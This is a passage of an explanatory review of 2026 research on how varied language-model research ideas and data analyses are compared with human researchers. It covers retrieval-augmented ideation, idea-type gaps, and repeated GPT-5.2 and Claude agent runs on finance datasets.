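Many systems put published papers in the prompt to give a model material for new ideas. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes the ideas more varied. The study collected 45,000 ideas on 15 machine-learning topics from ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

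The researchers compared five ways of choosing papers:

- papers similar in meaning to the topic
- highly cited papers on the topic
- papers linked by meaning, shared concepts and citations
- one central paper and its references
- a "chain of ideas" that follows citations backward and forward in time

For every topic, each strategy produced ten sets of eight papers. A model wrote five ideas from each set, in separate calls, for a total of 50. For comparison, it also wrote 50 ideas from the topic alone. Wang and colleagues measured diversity as the average cosine distance between ideas, both among the five ideas from one set and among all 50.

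When the four models released in 2025 read papers, their ideas from the same set of papers were 5.6% to 17.9% less diverse than ideas generated without papers, depending on the strategy for choosing papers. Across all ten sets, however, four strategies raised diversity by 10.2% to 18.1%. The exception, the chain of ideas, left diversity almost unchanged (−0.8%) and also chose the sets of papers that were most similar to one another.

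Asking repeatedly for ideas from the same eight papers is therefore a poor way to get variety. To see why, Wang and colleagues removed one paper at a time and measured how much the model's word probabilities changed for an idea it had already written. In 79.3% of ideas, one or two papers had the largest influence on all four parts of the proposal, from its motivation to its test plan. Two ideas from the same set shared the most influential paper for a given part about 40% of the time, compared with the 12.5% expected by chance.

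The order of the papers also strongly affected the models. Even after the researchers shuffled the papers, the first one accounted for 22% to 35% of the measured influence. Ideas were more varied when different papers dominated them, but this is a correlation, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether deliberately spreading the influence would increase variety.

The 2024 system gave Claude a different random selection of papers each time, and its total still leveled off. All the papers came from one pool of at most 120 on a narrow topic, so the selections may have been too similar. In Wang and colleagues' data, sets of papers that were further apart were associated with more varied ideas. A survey by Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, describes evidence that better retrieval often makes output less diverse, because models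 stick too closely to the passages they receive. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, gave agents shared starting papers in many fields and concluded that the resulting ideas did not substantially expand the range of research.

Wang and colleagues' study also measures diversity only by embedding distance. This is a particular problem here because models reuse terms from the papers they are given. Two ideas based on different papers may use different vocabulary but the same method, which would exaggerate the benefit of changing the papers. The pattern held when the researchers compared only the titles, core ideas or methods, but those comparisons used embeddings too.

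Changing the papers had little effect on average quality. A model judge gave the ideas written without papers an average of 5.83 out of 10, and the averages for the five strategies ranged from 5.72 to 5.91.

### Do newer models repeat themselves less?

Limited evidence suggests that newer models produce more varied ideas. Wang and colleagues compared one model from 2025 and one from 2026 in each of four families, Qwen, Gemma, Nemotron and GLM. Without retrieved papers in the prompt, the average distance between ideas was 0.027 higher for the 2026 models. With papers, it was almost the same for both years, because retrieval raised diversity by an average of 0.015 in the 2025 models and lowered it by the same amount in the 2026 models.

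The average combines opposite changes in different model families. Qwen's ideas became more diverse, while Nemotron's became less so. The choice of model also seems to affect diversity more than a year of progress does. Among three closed models, the average distance without papers ranged from 0.273 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.347 for Claude Haiku 4.5, a gap nearly three times as large as the change from 2025 to 2026.

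The extra variety may also have come partly from weaker ideas. For ideas generated without papers, the model judge's quality scores were 0.34 points lower for the 2026 models than for the 2025 models. This drop is uncertain as well, because the judge's quality scores correlated at only 0.31 with those of three PhD students on a small sample.

Qiu and colleagues, by contrast, found more repetition within newer models on most measures. The disagreement could be due to their prompts, which did not ask for research ideas, or to the choice of models.

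Wang and colleagues ran the same four 2026 models with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning raised average quality from 5.71 to 6.04 but slightly lowered overall diversity, from 0.424 to 0.413. Three of the four models became less diverse, and only Gemma improved on both measures. Bao and colleagues found a wider spread among reasoning models, which is another possible reason to expect more variety from newer models, but they compared different models, which may differ in many other ways.

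Even this comparison was not perfectly controlled. The researchers used a top-p cutoff of 0.95 with reasoning on and each model's default in the other runs, which could explain part of the small drop. The two studies also measured different things. Bao and colleagues measured how a model's hypotheses varied across thousands of puzzles, while Wang and colleagues measured repeated ideas on one topic, which is closer to what a user sees when asking for more ideas.

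Repetition can also be measured without embeddings, by sorting ideas by content. Schaeffer and colleagues did this for 15 recent models on twelve general topics, using Claude Fable 5 to label the main idea of each response. Among responses that fit a recurring idea, 48% expressed the most common one. Asking for less typical answers reduced that share to 35%, and asking the models to write as a poet reduced it to 34%. Recent models thus still repeat the same ideas on general topics, but we can't tell from these labels whether they do so less than the models of 2024. The most direct test for research ideas would be to repeat the 4,000-idea experiment with a current model and have people check the duplicates.

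## How do model-generated ideas differ from those of human researchers?

A model could produce 200 distinct ideas that are all of one kind, such as proposals to combine two existing methods, and counting duplicates would not reveal this. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* therefore compared the kinds of ideas that models and people produce. It started from 11,683 published papers, about half from three machine-learning conferences and the rest from *Nature Communications*, which covers many scientific fields.

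For each paper, a language model extracted the main innovation and rewrote it as a short proposal with a motivation and a method, which served as the human idea. A model also used the paper's discussion of related work to pick the earlier papers, about six on average, that had most directly shaped the idea. It was instructed to leave out any paper that the authors could have done without. Nine models then received the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers, and each wrote one new idea in the same format. The nine models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4-mini, and two models each from the GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 families.

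GPT-5.4-mini labeled every idea on two axes, each with seven categories. The first axis, the "opportunity pattern," is the reason a study is needed: a contradiction, a missing explanation, overly narrow assumptions, missing evidence, disconnected lines of work, a risk of failure, or a shortage of resources. The second, the "method paradigm," is how the study contributes: combining existing work, extending it to new conditions, making it more reliable, deriving theory, measuring something, building a tool, or searching for a better solution.

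The researchers drew these categories from US funding agencies' guidance and refined them on 150 papers. Two of the researchers checked the model's labels on the same papers and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.84 for opportunities and 0.81 for methods, where 1 is perfect agreement). They could see the model's labels while judging, which probably raised the agreement.

### Connecting existing work or changing it

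A "bridge" opportunity is a gap between lines of work that nobody has connected, and a "synthesis" method contributes by combining existing work. Suppose a model reads several papers on hurricanes, some about predicting a storm's path and others about predicting its strength. A bridge opportunity would be that the two lines of work have developed separately, and a synthesis method would be a single framework that uses techniques from both.

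Bridges motivated 12.1% of the human ideas, compared with 47.1% to 64.2% for the nine models. Synthesis was the main method in 5.1% of human ideas and in 22.5% to 38.7% of the models' ideas. The gap was wider in machine learning than in the natural sciences:

| | Machine learning: people | Machine learning: models | *Nature Communications*: people | *Nature Communications*: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
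| Bridge opportunities | 14.0% | 58.7–82.3% | 10.2% | 24.3–54.2% |
| Synthesis methods | 6.6% | 35.5–59.9% | 3.4% | 8.8–19.5% |
| Entropy, opportunities | 0.95 | 0.38–0.70 | 0.82 | 0.53–0.73 |
| Entropy, methods | 0.97 | 0.64–0.90 | 0.79 | 0.57–0.74 |

Entropy is scaled so that 1 means an even spread over the seven categories. Across all papers, the entropy of research opportunities was 0.926 for humans and 0.550 to 0.758 for the models. This is equivalent to people using about 6.1 of the seven opportunity patterns evenly, and the models 2.9 to 4.4. The difference was smaller for methods, where the equivalent numbers were 6.0 for people and 4.1 to 5.5 for the models.

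To see what kinds of ideas the models were missing, the researchers compared human ideas with those from two of the models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They had GPT-5.4-mini reduce each idea to one sentence, then compared the main verbs. The verb was "integrate" or a close equivalent in 34.2% of the models' ideas and 2.4% of the human ones. People proposed replacing something in 9.1% of their ideas, compared with 0.9% for the models. "Decouple" was the main verb in 2.3% of human ideas and 0.2% of the models'.

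In the hurricane example, a replacement idea might swap out a component of a forecasting model that fails whenever a storm turns sharply. A decoupling idea might split a training score that mixes errors in path with errors in strength, so that each error can be corrected separately. Both ideas require knowing what is wrong inside an existing method, whereas a bridge only requires noticing that two methods exist.

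Ideas can be specific even when many of them fall into the same category. The labeling model also rated how precisely each idea identified a bottleneck, on a scale from 0 to 3. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas scored slightly higher than the human papers (2.60 versus 2.56) and contained less boilerplate, even though 58.7% of its machine-learning ideas were bridges.

The prompt may have encouraged the model to combine ideas, since it addressed the model as a scientist "skilled at synthesizing ideas." With more neutral wording, the share of bridges fell from 49.7% to 44.9% for Qwen3-8B but rose from 52.2% to 54.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both prompts still presented several papers and asked for one idea, which may itself encourage a model to combine them.

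When the researchers replaced the abstracts of a sample of 1,000 papers with summaries that the models had written from the full texts, bridges became more common for both models. Switching reasoning on raised the share of bridges to 71.1% for Qwen3-8B and 59.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Wang and colleagues also saw a slight drop in diversity when they switched reasoning on.

### Same problem, different approach

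The gap study could not show which problems the models would have picked for themselves, because the researchers chose what the models read. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) let agents do their own searching. They collected the literature through 2025 in four areas of AI research: machine-learning systems, code generation, automated research, and world models, which predict how an environment will change. Agents wrote proposals from this literature, and the researchers compared them with 11,566 papers that appeared in the same areas between January and August 2026.

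The agents ran on six models under four conditions. Some received only a description of the area. Others also received a topic, a map of the area's most common tasks and methods, or a topic plus access to proposals that other agents had written earlier. The agents wrote 300 proposals for each combination of model, condition and area.

A language model summarized each proposal and paper under five headings: contribution type, problem, motivation, proposed approach and research plan. For every 2026 paper, software retrieved the five most similar proposals in a population, and GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether any of them agreed with the paper under each heading. As a human benchmark, the researchers compared each 2026 paper with the other 2026 papers in the same way.

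On a combined score that gives rare matches more weight, the populations reached 18% of the human benchmark on average. They did somewhat better on the literature they cited, at 26%, and no population reached half of the benchmark on either measure. Zhong and colleagues give separate match rates for two of the models. Averaged over the four areas and four conditions, they are:

| Share of 2026 papers matched by | Problem | Motivation | Approach | Research plan |
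|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other 2026 papers | 24.3% | 35.9% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.4% | 12.1% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.0% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.04% |

Zhong and colleagues' central result is that Llama's proposals matched a paper's problem about four times as often as its approach, and DeepSeek's about nine times as often. The researchers conclude that models have more trouble turning a problem into a concrete approach than finding the problem.

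One example concerns mixture-of-experts models, which contain many subnetworks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. A device with too little memory to hold every expert has to fetch some from slower storage, which takes time. In a 2026 paper, researchers trained the component that picks experts to favor recently used ones. Qwen3.8-27B instead proposed leaving the mixture-of-experts model unchanged and using the topic of the prompt to predict which experts to load early. In another proposal, Qwen3.8-27B did suggest retraining the component that picks experts, so it was capable of proposing the human approach.

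The table supports the conclusion less strongly than the raw rates suggest. Human papers also match one another about five times as often on problems as on approaches, because an approach is more specific. As a share of the human rate, Llama did no worse on approaches (31%) than on problems (26%), while DeepSeek declined from 8% on problems to 5% on approaches and 1% on research plans. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that this difference in specificity explains part of the pattern, and that Llama stayed at a similar fraction of the human rate throughout.

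The human benchmark also had an advantage in size, because each 2026 paper had between 1,135 and 5,187 other papers to match but only 300 proposals. The researchers therefore enlarged the sets of proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite by 3.8 to 17 times under two of the conditions, to equal the number of human papers. Matching rose slowly and leveled off well below the human benchmark, so size explains little of the gap. Some of the remaining gap could reflect information that the agents lacked, since people writing in the summer of 2026 could read papers from that spring.

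### Is the choice of problem narrow, or the way of solving it?

In the gap study, the models' reasons for doing a study were more concentrated than their methods, while *IdeaTaste* locates the main shortfall in the approach. These findings seem to disagree, but the two studies measured different things. The judge in *IdeaTaste* decided whether a proposal and a paper addressed the same problem, whereas the labels in the gap study record the kind of reason given for the work. For example, a paper and a proposal could both address slow loading of experts, with the paper presenting it as a shortage of memory and the proposal as a missing link between two literatures. *IdeaTaste* would count them as addressing the same problem, but the gap study would put them in different categories.

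*IdeaTaste* also contains evidence that models choose from a narrow range of problems when given little guidance. Zhong and colleagues labeled the task and method of each human paper on automated research and of an equal number of DeepSeek proposals. The 2026 human papers covered 200 different tasks, while agents given only a description of the area covered 36. The tasks the agents missed made up half of the human total when weighted by frequency.

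Giving agents topics and access to earlier proposals largely fixed this. They covered 192 tasks and missed only 5.5% of the human total, although part of the improvement came from each proposal carrying more labels. But they still missed about half of the human combinations of task and method, and their score for matching human ideas in the main experiment was barely higher, at 1.83% compared with 1.67%.

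Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *PreScience*, reached a similar conclusion by simulating a year of AI research. Their software predicted which authors would work together and which earlier papers each team would build on. GPT-5 then wrote a title and abstract for each simulated paper, and later simulated papers could build on it. The simulated papers were less diverse than real papers from the same period, even though the predicted teams and the earlier papers they drew on were more diverse than the real ones. Ajith and colleagues infer that most of the narrowing happened when GPT-5 used those earlier papers to produce a new contribution. Over the simulated year, new papers also became more similar to earlier simulated ones.

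All three studies found that models build contributions differently from people, and the gap study and *PreScience* found that models do so in a narrower range of ways. The evidence on which problems models choose is more mixed, because it depends on how much direction the researchers gave. *IdeaTaste* also found a narrow range of contribution types. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite proposed a new method at least 99% of the time in every area and condition, while human researchers more often wrote empirical analyses or built datasets and tools.

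### Does different mean worse?

Published papers are a filtered sample of human ideas. Researchers drop many projects before publication and change others after an experiment fails or a reviewer objects, while the models' ideas in the gap study were first attempts. Perhaps people also start with many bridge ideas and abandon most of them.

The filter would have to be strong to explain the whole gap. If researchers started with the same share of bridges as the least bridge-heavy model (47.1%), their other ideas would have to be published at about 6.5 times the rate of bridges to produce the 12.1% share found in papers. The gap study acknowledges that real researchers draw on failed attempts and feedback, but it has no sample of abandoned human ideas to test this.

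Zhong and colleagues answer the objection more directly. Many of the 2026 papers they use are preprints that no journal or conference had reviewed, and they argue that releasing even a weak paper shows that its authors thought the direction worth pursuing. This addresses the filter of peer review, but their comparison still leaves out abandoned projects. They also state in an appendix that a low match rate does not by itself imply low quality, although they conclude in the main text that it reflects "a deficit in research taste."

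#### How much a reading list gives away

The related work in the gap study raises a separate problem, because the model that selected this work had already seen the idea it led to. In *Reconstruction*, Chen, Fei and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a paper's idea can be recovered from its references. They gave seven models the titles and abstracts of works cited in 643 papers from six fields, including only works that appeared before the paper citing them. Each model wrote five hypotheses per paper, and other models judged whether each hypothesis matched the paper's actual idea.

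Between 3.4% and 15.0% of a model's hypotheses matched, depending on the model and field. But for about 55% of papers, at least one of the five hypotheses from the field's best model matched. Memory of the published papers probably doesn't explain this, because the best models still averaged 12.4% on papers that appeared after the latest estimated training cutoff. Chen and colleagues had not yet checked the judges against people, so the true rates could differ.

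A reading list can therefore reveal a good deal about the idea that came from it. In the gap study, this should have helped the models reproduce human ideas, which would make the measured gap too small. Listing the papers behind an idea may also lead a model to combine them, which would make the share of bridges too large. Giving human researchers the same six abstracts would help separate the two effects, since any such influence would also apply to people.

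The agents in *IdeaTaste* chose their own reading, so the main risk of leakage was that newer models had seen the 2026 papers in training. Zhong and colleagues found no sign that such exposure helped. The two models trained before 2026 reached 26% of the human benchmark for ideas, and the four newer models reached 14%.

#### Good ideas that nobody published

*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) scored 200 AI research ideas by their similarity to papers from the following 30 months. An idea scored higher if the matching paper was highly cited or appeared at a top conference. An idea that matched no paper scored zero, though it may be a good idea that nobody has tried. Among ideas written with the help of retrieved papers, those that a model judge considered more novel tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.29).

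Jiang takes this as a sign that model judges overrate ideas that merely sound novel. But a truly original idea is also less likely to resemble later papers, so the correlation could arise either because the judges are bad or because the score penalizes originality. Jiang acknowledges this "conformity bias" and notes that an idea that scores zero may be one nobody has pursued yet.

Zhong and colleagues asked 11 experienced reviewers to rate 96 proposals and 96 of the human papers without knowing which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals averaged 50 for expected success and the papers 71. The gap was 15 points for matched proposals and papers and 26 points for unmatched ones. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were weaker directions, not overlooked opportunities.

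This evidence is suggestive, but the comparison favored the papers. Reviewers read the abstract of each document, and the abstract of a finished paper usually reports that the method worked, which makes success easy to predict. The blinding was also imperfect, since reviewers labeled 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39% of the papers. Proposals with and without a match both scored 11 points below the papers on overall rating.

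The ratings also show that matching human work is a poor guide to quality. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of the six models but received the lowest overall rating (22.5). DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer, yet its proposals averaged 46.9, close to the papers' 49.5, and scored higher than the papers on soundness, presentation and contribution. Reviewers saw only 16 proposals per model, so the exact scores are uncertain, but the difference between these two models is large.

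The unmatched proposals rarely repeated older work either. In automated research, 3.4% of the 2026 papers shared an approach with a paper from 2025 or earlier, compared with about 0.3% to 0.5% of DeepSeek's proposals. Many of DeepSeek's approaches were therefore unlike both earlier and later human work. They may be original, or researchers may have had good reasons to avoid them.

Carrying out the ideas is a better way to compare them. The execution experiment by Si and colleagues also avoids the selection that publication introduces, because its human ideas were written for the study rather than taken from published papers. After researchers carried out the projects, scores for the model's ideas fell by 1.0 to 2.0 points on a ten-point scale, depending on the measure, while scores for the human ideas fell by at most 0.6 points. This is good evidence that reviewers had overrated the model's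 ideas on paper. It is weaker evidence that the model's ideas were worse than the human ones, because the difference in final scores was not statistically significant when each of the 43 ideas counted as one data point. The model dates from 2024, and current models might do better.

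## Given the same data and question, do repeated runs choose the same analysis?

Repeated runs of one model make the same choice at most analytic decisions, but the few on which they differ can be enough to produce opposite conclusions. The most detailed evidence comes from two finance experiments published in March 2026. Both build on the study in which 164 human teams tested six hypotheses about European stock-index futures. One experiment gave GPT-5.2 the same task and data description as the human teams, and the other gave Claude agents a similar task with different data.

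### Writing the analysis without seeing the data

In *AI "Errors"*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu repeated the human study as closely as they could. The trading records are confidential, so the researchers could not send them to an outside company's model. Instead, they gave GPT-5.2 the same instructions and clarifications as the human teams, a description of each column, and nine sample rows. In each run, GPT-5.2 wrote one Python program to test all six hypotheses. The researchers' software ran the program on the real data and checked for an estimate and a standard error on every hypothesis. If the program failed, GPT-5.2 received the error message and could repair the code, up to eight times. The study analyzes 158 runs.

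To find out which specification each program used, the researchers made a separate call to GPT-5.2 with the finished code and a table of forks and options from the human study. For each fork, GPT-5.2 had to name one main option, cite the lines of code that showed it, and rate its confidence from 1 to 5. If no option fit, it picked the closest. The call that generated the code never included the table, so the table could not influence the analysis. The human teams reported their own choices in a survey.

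The table has seven forks for the question about market efficiency, which combine into 1,440 specifications. The effective number of options, 1/Σp², shows how evenly the teams and runs were spread at each fork:

| Fork | Options available | Human teams | GPT-5.2 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trades near the open and close | 2 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Days to exclude | 2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Treatment of outliers | 3 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
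| Model of the trend | 3 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Sampling frequency | 4 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Measure of efficiency | 2 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Return interval | 5 | 4.2 | 2.1 |

At each of the first four forks, all the runs, or all but one, made the same choice. The choice of efficiency measure was the only one that varied about as much as it did among the human teams. GPT-5.2's choices at different forks were also more often correlated than the human teams' choices were, so its complete specifications varied even less than you would expect from looking at each fork separately.

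### Narrower choices, but not always closer estimates

The next table compares the interquartile ranges (IQRs) of the estimates, in percentage points a year. The "projected" columns replace each estimate with the result of the listed specification closest to the one the run or team used. The realized spread is the part of the trading spread that the provider of a standing offer keeps as gross profit. Client trades are those an exchange member makes for a customer.

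| Trend | GPT-5.2, reported | Humans, reported | GPT-5.2, projected | Humans, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 4.2 | 6.7 | 3.5 | 28.2 |
| Realized spread | 8.4 | 7.5 | 9.1 | 354 |
| Clients' share of volume | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| Clients' realized spread | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 15.4 |
| Clients' use of market orders | 4.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Clients' trading revenue | 4.5 | 21.4 | 9.0 | 60,228 |

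In the reported estimates, GPT-5.2 had a smaller spread than the human teams on three questions, an equal spread on one, and a larger spread on two. After projection, its spread was smaller than theirs on all six, mostly because projection increased the human spread on every question. GPT-5.2's own spread fell on three questions and rose on the other three.

#### What projection removes

Projection removes every difference that the table of forks does not list, including programming errors. This matters most for clients' use of market orders, which execute immediately against a standing offer. GPT-5.2's median estimate was that this use grew by 0.5% a year, but a tenth of its estimates were 120% or more. After projection the IQR was zero, so the listed forks cannot account for those high estimates.

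One possible cause, which the paper does not test, is that the column identifying market orders begins only in November 2009, years after the data start. A program that counted the earlier blanks as "no" would show market orders jumping from zero and report enormous growth. The prompt mentioned that starting date, but GPT-5.2 could not open the files and see the blanks.

#### What projection puts back

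Projection also brings back extreme results that the human teams had probably avoided. On the efficiency question, 58% of the teams estimated the trend by averaging relative changes (the percentage change from one period to the next). About a third of the teams sampled the data daily. Combining these choices can produce extreme estimates when a measure is noisy.

Suppose a measure alternates between 1 and 2 from day to day, with no long-run trend. Its daily changes of +100% and −50% average +25%, and multiplying by 250 trading days gives growth of more than 6,000% a year. A team that got such a result would probably have looked for the problem. Huang, Menkveld and Yu suggest that some teams tuned their treatment of outliers to remove extreme estimates. The projected specification leaves out such adjustments, so the extreme estimates reappear. No GPT-5.2 run averaged relative changes, so projection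 produced no such values for its runs.

The researchers explain the extreme values differently, through Jensen's inequality. Menkveld's slides for a June 2026 conference write M for the ratio of one period's value to the previous one and give the relation as

E(M₁) × E(M₂) × … < E(M₁ × M₂ × …)

Compounding the average short-term change would then understate the long-term change, which could produce the very low human estimates for market efficiency. But the inequality does not hold for every series. In the alternating example, compounding overstates the change, because the average ratio of 1.25 squares to 1.56 while the true two-day ratio is always 1. A purely downward bias also cannot explain the long upper tails in the projected human estimates for the realized spread, clients' share of volume and clients' use of market orders.

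In either case, GPT-5.2 avoided a method that can produce absurd results. In a blog post, Menkveld calls this a "benevolent" AI error, because the paper counts any departure from the human results as an error, even one that removes a bias.

#### How much weight the projected results can bear

To find which analysis choices contributed to the gap, the researchers scored each option by multiplying how much the estimates differed when analysts chose it by how much more often people chose it than GPT-5.2 did. For the spread of the efficiency estimates, daily sampling scored about 475 and averaging relative changes about 105. Apart from sampling frequency and the trend model, no analysis choice scored above 11. The scores treat each choice separately, so they don't measure the effect of changing one choice while keeping the rest.

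Whether GPT-5.2's projected IQR is smaller than the human one also depends on which people it is compared with. Huang, Menkveld and Yu selected eight human results that ranked in the top quarter for researcher quality, reproducibility and peer ratings. These results had projected IQRs of 2.1 for the realized spread and 3.4 for clients' realized spread, compared with 9.1 and 6.4 for GPT-5.2. Eight results are too few for a precise IQR, but they suggest that much of the variation among human results comes from a minority of specifications with extreme results.

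Projection can also shift the center of the estimates. GPT-5.2's median projected estimate for market efficiency was a rise of 3.5% a year, although 90% of the estimates its programs produced were 3.4% or lower. The projected figures are useful for comparing choices at the listed forks, but they are a poor substitute for the results a user would have received.

### Agents that could explore the data

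Gao and Xiao gave their 150 Claude agents much more freedom. The agents could open the SPY trading records (66 gigabytes, over 7 billion rows), run code, look at the results and change their approach. Each wrote a report of 2,000 to 4,000 words. A typical agent took 53 minutes and cost $3.17. Gao and Xiao launched 153 agents, but two reached their spending limit and one produced nothing.

The results below come from the first stage, before the agents received reviews or saw other agents' reports. The agents reported their estimates in different units, so a separate Claude agent read each agent's code and converted the estimates to percent per year. The fourth column gives the IQRs among agents that took the same option at the main fork.

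| Trend | Median | IQR | IQR within options | Main fork | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.06 | 2.43 | 1.45–2.73 | Autocorrelation or variance ratio | 16% |
| Quoted spread | −6.21 | 0.43 | 0.003–0.11 | Level or logarithm | 88% |
| Realized spread | 4.75 | 5.28 | 1.26–3.26 | How to weight trades | 14% |
| Trading volume | 5.84 | 10.69 | 0.11–0.25 | Dollars or shares | 95% |
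| Volatility | 3.08 | 0.54 | 0.005–0.12 | Level or logarithm | 21% |
| Price impact | −10.31 | 10.34 | 1.35–2.59 | Measure of impact | 62% |

Price impact is how much trading moves the price. The median and overall IQR for price impact cover all 150 agents, but the range of IQRs within options excludes six agents that used a rare third measure. On four of the six questions, the IQR was more than three times the median agent's standard error. It would have been about 1.35 times if the estimates had varied only as much as that standard error implies.

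The agents disagreed least where the instructions defined the quantity. The instructions defined the quoted spread exactly, but the question on trading volume was only whether "daily trading volume" had changed.

#### Two answers about trading volume

The ninety agents that measured volume in dollars found growth of about 6% a year, while the sixty that counted shares found a decline of nearly 5%. The results differed because the fund's price had risen. Within each group the agents agreed closely, with an interquartile range of 0.25 percentage points for dollars and 0.11 for shares.

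Gao and Xiao report in their later paper that all 150 volume estimates were statistically significant. A user who ran only one agent would have received a statistically significant estimate in one direction or the other, and the standard error would not have shown that another agent might find the opposite.

The choice between dollars and shares explains 95% of the variance. It would explain more than 99% if every estimate were as close to its group's median as the two small IQRs suggest, so a few outlying estimates must account for most of the remainder.

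#### When one fork seems to explain little

The main analytic choice explains less than a quarter of the variance on three questions, but on two of them the disagreement follows a clearer pattern than that low share suggests.

For volatility, the choice between levels and logarithms explains only 21% of the variance in estimates, but it accounts for nearly all the disagreement among typical agents. Agents that made the same choice had almost identical estimates, with interquartile ranges (IQRs) of at most 0.12. The two measures differ because a few extreme estimates can dominate the variance but have little effect on the IQR.

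For market efficiency, two forks interact. Agents chose a measure, such as autocorrelation or the variance ratio, and whether to keep the sign of a deviation from a random walk or only its absolute size. Keeping the sign lowered the median trend among agents that used autocorrelation but raised it from −0.02% to 5.5% a year among those that used the variance ratio. These opposite effects partly cancel when all the agents are pooled, so neither fork explains much alone. When Gao and Xiao divided the autocorrelation agents by both whether they kept the sign and which return interval they used, the IQRs within the groups were only 0.02 to 0.34.

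The realized spread is the exception. Estimates from agents that weighted trades the same way still had IQRs of 1.26 to 3.26 points, and none of the forks that Gao and Xiao tested explained more than 14% of the variance. Calculating this spread requires several further decisions, such as how long after a trade to check the price. Some of the disagreement probably comes from combinations of these smaller choices.

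### What the experiments have in common

In both experiments, a few decisions in the analysis accounted for much of the disagreement, and the models never used some options that were common among human analysts. All 158 GPT-5.2 runs and all 150 Claude agents estimated trends by regressing a measure on time, while most human teams averaged relative changes. Gao and Xiao suggest that their instructions, which asked for an average yearly change, may have encouraged regression. That cannot be the whole explanation for GPT-5.2, because the human teams in that comparison worked from the same instructions.

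Older OpenAI models were less uniform in their choice of trend model. Huang, Menkveld and Yu also report pooled results for the efficiency question from 620 runs of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and o3, of which 169 averaged relative changes. None of the 169 came from GPT-5.2, so the other three models used this method in 37% of their 462 runs. The researchers describe the models' choices as qualitatively similar, which is accurate for data cleaning but not for the trend model. GPT-5.2's complete agreement on the trend model is therefore not typical of language models, or even of OpenAI's models.

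How much a fork matters also depends on the question. When GPT-5.2 measured clients' share of trading volume, 80 runs counted euros and 78 counted contracts, a more even split than the human teams' 50 to 114. Yet the IQR was only 0.1 points. A higher price raises the value of client trades and of all trades by about the same proportion, so it almost cancels out in the share. In the SPY data, the equivalent choice between dollars and shares reversed the trend, because the question was about total volume, where price doesn't cancel out.

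#### Does seeing the data make a difference?

Gao and Xiao argue that agents that explore data may choose different methods from a model that writes code without seeing the data. This is plausible because an agent can plot a measure, notice a strange spike and decide to remove it, while GPT-5.2 could learn about the data only from the description and error messages. About 15% of the Claude agents treated outliers, compared with none of the GPT-5.2 runs.

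Exploring the data could widen the range of analyses if agents notice different problems and respond in different ways, or narrow it if they all see the same problem and settle on the same fix. The two experiments cannot show which effect is stronger, because they also differ in their models, data and prompts, and share only one of their six questions. On that question, GPT-5.2's reported estimates had an IQR of 4.2 points and the Claude agents' had an IQR of 2.4, but the markets and periods were different. The model matters even when agents have the same tools. Gao and Xiao's 35 Codex agents could explore the SPY data just as the Claude agents could, but their estimates had a smaller IQR on every question.

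#### One model and many people

The comparison with human teams also sets repeated runs of one model against many different people. James O'Donovan, who discussed Menkveld's paper at the June conference, pointed out that this difference may explain part of the lower spread among the model's runs. He suggested that a closer human equivalent would be one person making the same judgment on different days.

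O'Donovan also noted that the human teams had to write a paper, which forced them to justify and reconsider their choices, while GPT-5.2 had to produce only code. But the Claude agents wrote reports and still all used regression on time. This suggests that having to write a report does not by itself lead a model to consider the methods that humans used and the models missed.

### Had the models seen the human study?

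An early version of the human study's paper went online in November 2021, so GPT-5.2 may have been trained on it. To check, Huang, Menkveld and Yu gave GPT-5.2 the first half of several passages and asked it to continue. Its continuations were quite different from the originals. For example, the rest of the real abstract mentions the 164 teams and the effect of peer review, but GPT-5.2's version mentions neither. The model also had no web access during the experiment, and its prompt included an instruction not to draw on the paper.

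This is only weak evidence against exposure, as the researchers acknowledge, because a model can learn from a document without being able to recite it. The prompt also named the paper, which could have helped the model connect the task with anything it had learned about the study.

The researchers argue that any exposure to the human study would have made GPT-5.2's choices more like the human ones, so the true gap is at least as large as the measured one. That is plausible for most forks, but it may be wrong for the most important one. The human study's paper explains how averaging relative changes can bias a trend. A model that had learned this might avoid the method, which would make its choices less like those of the human teams.

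Gao and Xiao's experiment is less exposed to this problem because its data and five of its six questions were new. But the agents' instructions closely followed the human study's format, and the efficiency question was almost word for word the same. SPY is also one of the most studied funds in finance, so the Claude models had probably learned standard ways to analyze it. Gao and Xiao say this may have narrowed the agents' choices.

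## Why do some experiments find as much variety among AI analysts as among human teams?

The finance experiments found that AI analysts chose from a narrower range of methods than people did, but other experiments from 2026 concluded that AI analysts disagree about as widely as human teams. Much of the conflict arises because the experiments counted different things. Researchers can count estimates, specifications or final conclusions, and a group of analysts can vary a lot on one of these and very little on another.

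### Agents on the immigration question

The best case for variety comes from Alizadeh and colleagues, who had coding agents study whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, a question 73 human teams had already studied. They ran Anthropic's Claude Code 20 times on Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex 20 times on GPT-5.5, and compared these runs with 20 of the human teams, drawn at random.

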